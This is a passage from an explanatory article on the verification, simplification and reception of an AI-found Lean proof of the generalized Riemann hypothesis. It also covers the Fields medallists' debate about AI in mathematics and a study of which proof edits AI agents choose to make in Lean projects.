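Some checkers could not give a verdict at first. The copies of con-leche and con-ron included with Lean could not check the proof because they did not support one of its data types, so Sutherland had to use a newer version of con-leche. Lean4Lean reached its step limit on five modules and accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. None of these checkers had rejected the proof. They had stopped without a verdict, which is safer than guessing.

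Comparator was still running that evening. By the next day, it had confirmed the statement, and the official kernel and con-ron had accepted the exported proof. These final checks used a plain data file, so no malicious code in the Lean sources could interfere with them. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct that day.

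Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, which is made by the company whose model found the proof. This would be a weakness if readers had to trust the results, but Sutherland published the logs, files and commands needed to repeat the checks. Dozens of people compiled the code themselves and got the same exported proof.

A rare fault in a proof checker matters most for a famous conjecture like the Riemann hypothesis. But for this result to be wrong, several kernels, including con-leche, would all have to have accepted the same invalid proof. Most number theorists also expected the hypothesis to be true.

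Checking a proof written in prose is much slower, as another proof posted the same day shows. Torres describes a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that also aimed to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. Ravi Vakil of Stanford put it online, and about eight hours later he reported that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Someone still has to work out whether those problems are real and whether Masullo can fix them.

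### The outline of the argument

People already understand part of Alpöge's proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the Lean code, divides the proof into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that follow from it.

The estimate concerns sums over the primes, minus their expected size. If the zeta function had a zero with real part 0.6, such a sum would keep swinging by about x^0.6. The proof shows that a combination of these sums stays below x^(1/2 + 9ε) throughout certain long ranges of x, however small ε is. With ε = 0.001, the exponent is 0.509. At x = 10^12, ignoring constant factors, the swings would reach 16 million, but the bound is only 1.3 million.

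The same reasoning excludes any zero to the right of 1/2, because we can always choose ε small enough. The zeros other than −2, −4, −6 and so on are symmetric about the point 1/2, so a zero on the left would have a partner on the right. They must therefore all have real part 1/2.

The hard part is proving the bound, which uses chains of theta lifts. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Terence Tao wrote that, from a very initial look, this seemed to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program (deep links between number theory and symmetry) and arithmetic geometry.

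In his post, Tao ranked three AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them, and put the Riemann hypothesis proof last. The other two were proofs that smooth fluid motion can break down without an external force, one for the Euler equations and one for the Navier–Stokes equations. The Euler proof was readable, while the Navier–Stokes proof had a clear strategy but still needed a proper write-up.

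### Shorter proofs and first explanations

When Alpöge released the proof, he predicted that people would simplify it massively, probably right away. Five days later Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at Waterloo who had already checked the original, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the short version proves the same five theorems. He ran Comparator on it with six kernels, and all six accepted it after five hours.

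The short version adds some reassurance about the original, because if the first proof had depended on an obscure fault in a checker, such a drastic rewriting would probably have removed whatever triggered the fault. It isn't independent evidence that the strategy works, since it is a rewriting of the first proof.

Longer code can be easier to read. Sernau's group also posted an edition meant for readers, which at 300,000 lines is about four times as long.

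Rubinstein has also been writing a guide in ordinary mathematical prose with the help of three AI tools. The guide grew from 164 pages on November 21 to 265 a day later. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further claims. It proves none of these claims outright, so readers still have to rely on Lean for them.

On December 2, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation of the hypothesis from an average over primes. It too omits the proof of a crucial arithmetic bound. Both authors can explain why a strong enough bound would imply the hypothesis, but neither has yet given a full human-readable proof of that bound.

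Others are working on it. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes a talk in Cambridge that nearly overfilled the lecture theatre.

These explanations can contain mistakes even though the Lean proof is correct. Torres cites an October paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's announced Navier–Stokes result does not match the written proof. Alpöge's proof did not have this problem at first because there was no written version. Anyone who writes one now has to check it against the code or formalize it again.

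### Using the theorem and using the ideas

Mathematicians can use the theorem without understanding its proof. In 1976 Gary Miller described a test for prime numbers that does a short calculation with a number called a base. A prime passes with every base. Eric Bach later showed that a composite number n must fail with some base no larger than 2(ln n)² if the hypothesis also holds for Dirichlet L-functions, which are similar to the zeta function and are used to study primes in sequences such as 7, 17, 27, 37. Testing a 100-digit number would then require at most about 106,000 bases.

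Alpöge's code proves the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions too, so Bach's guarantee no longer depends on a conjecture. (A slower test with an unconditional guarantee has existed since 2002.)

The Lean proof covers only Dirichlet L-functions, but other results need the hypothesis for a larger family of functions. In 1967, Christopher Hooley assumed it for such a family to prove a conjecture of Emil Artin's about remainders. The term "generalized Riemann hypothesis" can refer to either family. Alpöge expects the method to extend further, but finding out requires adapting the argument, using ideas from the proof. An AI system might do this without any person understanding the result.

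Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show which ideas are new, because Lean accepts a lemma from a 1970s paper and an original insight in the same way. Huiberts (2026) says in *This is normal bad work* that people who prove a theorem must at least explain which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known. Rubinstein's guide makes a start on this by listing the published results that the Lean code uses.

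The answer bears on a dispute about what AI can do. In October, Avigad (2026) observed in *The Future of Mathematics* that AI solutions to open problems had all combined available techniques by trying countless variations. The Riemann proof may be an exception. The communities' statement refers to its new ideas, and Alpöge was astonished by its long chain of theta lifts. But the proof also draws on a great deal of existing mathematics, and specialists have had only two weeks to separate the new ideas from the existing ones.

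### Is solving problems only a proxy?

Ten weeks before the proof appeared, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists (2026) argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI companies' race to solve famous problems was harming mathematics. They accepted that AI could solve major problems, but objected that "solving problems is only a tool and proxy" for the main goal, understanding.

The medallists argue that the proxy used to work because anyone who settled a famous question almost certainly had a new insight, which others then spent years simplifying until it could go into a textbook. AI can produce the solution without that insight reaching anyone. They also object to rushed announcements that fail to isolate the new methods or credit earlier work.

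A week earlier, Tao had given the example of the Navier–Stokes problem, which has little direct practical importance because engineers already simulate fluids well. The problem was valuable mainly for the mathematics people would develop while trying to solve it. Tao (2026) feared that a mostly AI-generated solution could contaminate the problem as a source of further advances.

The Riemann proof supports part of this complaint. Alpöge released it before there was a proper write-up, and the hardest part remains unexplained. But people began to explain and simplify the proof within days, and Alpöge has promised to help. It is too early to know whether this work will produce as much new mathematics as another few decades of failed attempts would have.

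Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but didn't sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he objects to its ranking of goals. Some mathematicians want understanding above all and solve problems to get it, while others want to solve problems and value understanding as a means. Gowers thinks having both kinds has been good for mathematics.

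He does agree that people learn from problems they fail to solve. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by taking differences of cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 have differences 7, 19, 37, 61. The differences of those are 12, 18, 24, and the differences of those are all 6. The attempt failed, but it helped him understand difference sequences much better when he later studied them at school, which a checked proof of the theorem would not have done.

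In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully understood, and that machine-made proofs that pass a formal check add to what people can build on, as the prime test does. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, agrees that understanding matters most but says universities and journals have long rewarded the number of papers. Doğan argues that it would be strange to blame machines for becoming efficient at what those institutions reward.

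People who mainly want reliability have already got most of what they need from the checks. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) says he cares about the consistency of mathematics and its reliability as a support for science. Avigad puts more weight on the choices mathematicians make about which questions are interesting and which solutions they like best. No training process could have scored Bernhard Riemann's lecture of the 1850s on the foundations of geometry, because its benefits took decades to appear.

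Formal proofs can be more or less useful to people. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean, but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

### What agents choose to work on

In a November study, *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026) compare how people and AI agents build formal proofs when they can choose what to do next. They used the histories of nine Lean projects, including one on Fermat's Last Theorem and one on sphere packing. Each history is a series of commits, or saved sets of changes. They gave an agent the project as it stood before each human commit, asked it to take the next step, and compared its changes with what people had done.

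The agents used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. In the table, "definition" also covers theorems and lemmas.

| Measure | People | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified definitions that contained `sorry` | 19% | 92% | 80% | 59% |
| Median characters changed per modified definition | 20 | 150 | 84 | 103 |
| Edited definitions with no link to others in the same commit | 38% | 77% | 69% | 82% |
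| Definitions removed | 4,913 | 408 | 618 | 57 |

People made small changes to connected parts of a proof and often deleted things. The agents mostly wrote one large block to fill a gap marked `sorry`, and left the rest alone.

Filling gaps is useful, but people sometimes leave them on purpose because they expect to change the statement. People later changed the statements of between 25% (GPT-5.2) and 48% (Claude) of the definitions with a `sorry` that the agents chose to work on. In those cases, the agents may have worked on proving something the project no longer needed.

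Gyevnár and DeDeo also measured where the edits fell in the network of definitions that use one another. The agents' edits were more likely than people's to fall near the edges, close to either the basic definitions or the final theorems. They tended not to fall in the densely connected middle, where Gyevnár and DeDeo expect to find a proof's main ideas.

The last measure is "surprise", the average of −log P over the tokens in a piece of code, where P is the probability that a language model trained on Lean gives each token. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 1/2 adds 0.7 to the sum, and one with probability 1/1000 adds 6.9. People's edits left the average almost unchanged, while the agents sought out proofs with high surprise and rewrote them in a more predictable style. If agents do this throughout a library, they could remove unusual methods that someone might have learned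 from.

The study infers the "preferences" in its title from what people chose to edit, not from asking mathematicians which version they liked better. It averages over projects with between one and 61 contributors.

The instruction was also very short, and removing every `sorry` is a reasonable reading of "take the next step". An agent that knew which gaps people had left deliberately might behave differently. These results show what three earlier models worked on when nobody told them which part mattered. They don't show that AI can't handle the middle of a proof, since Claude wrote most of the Riemann proof, including its hardest estimate.
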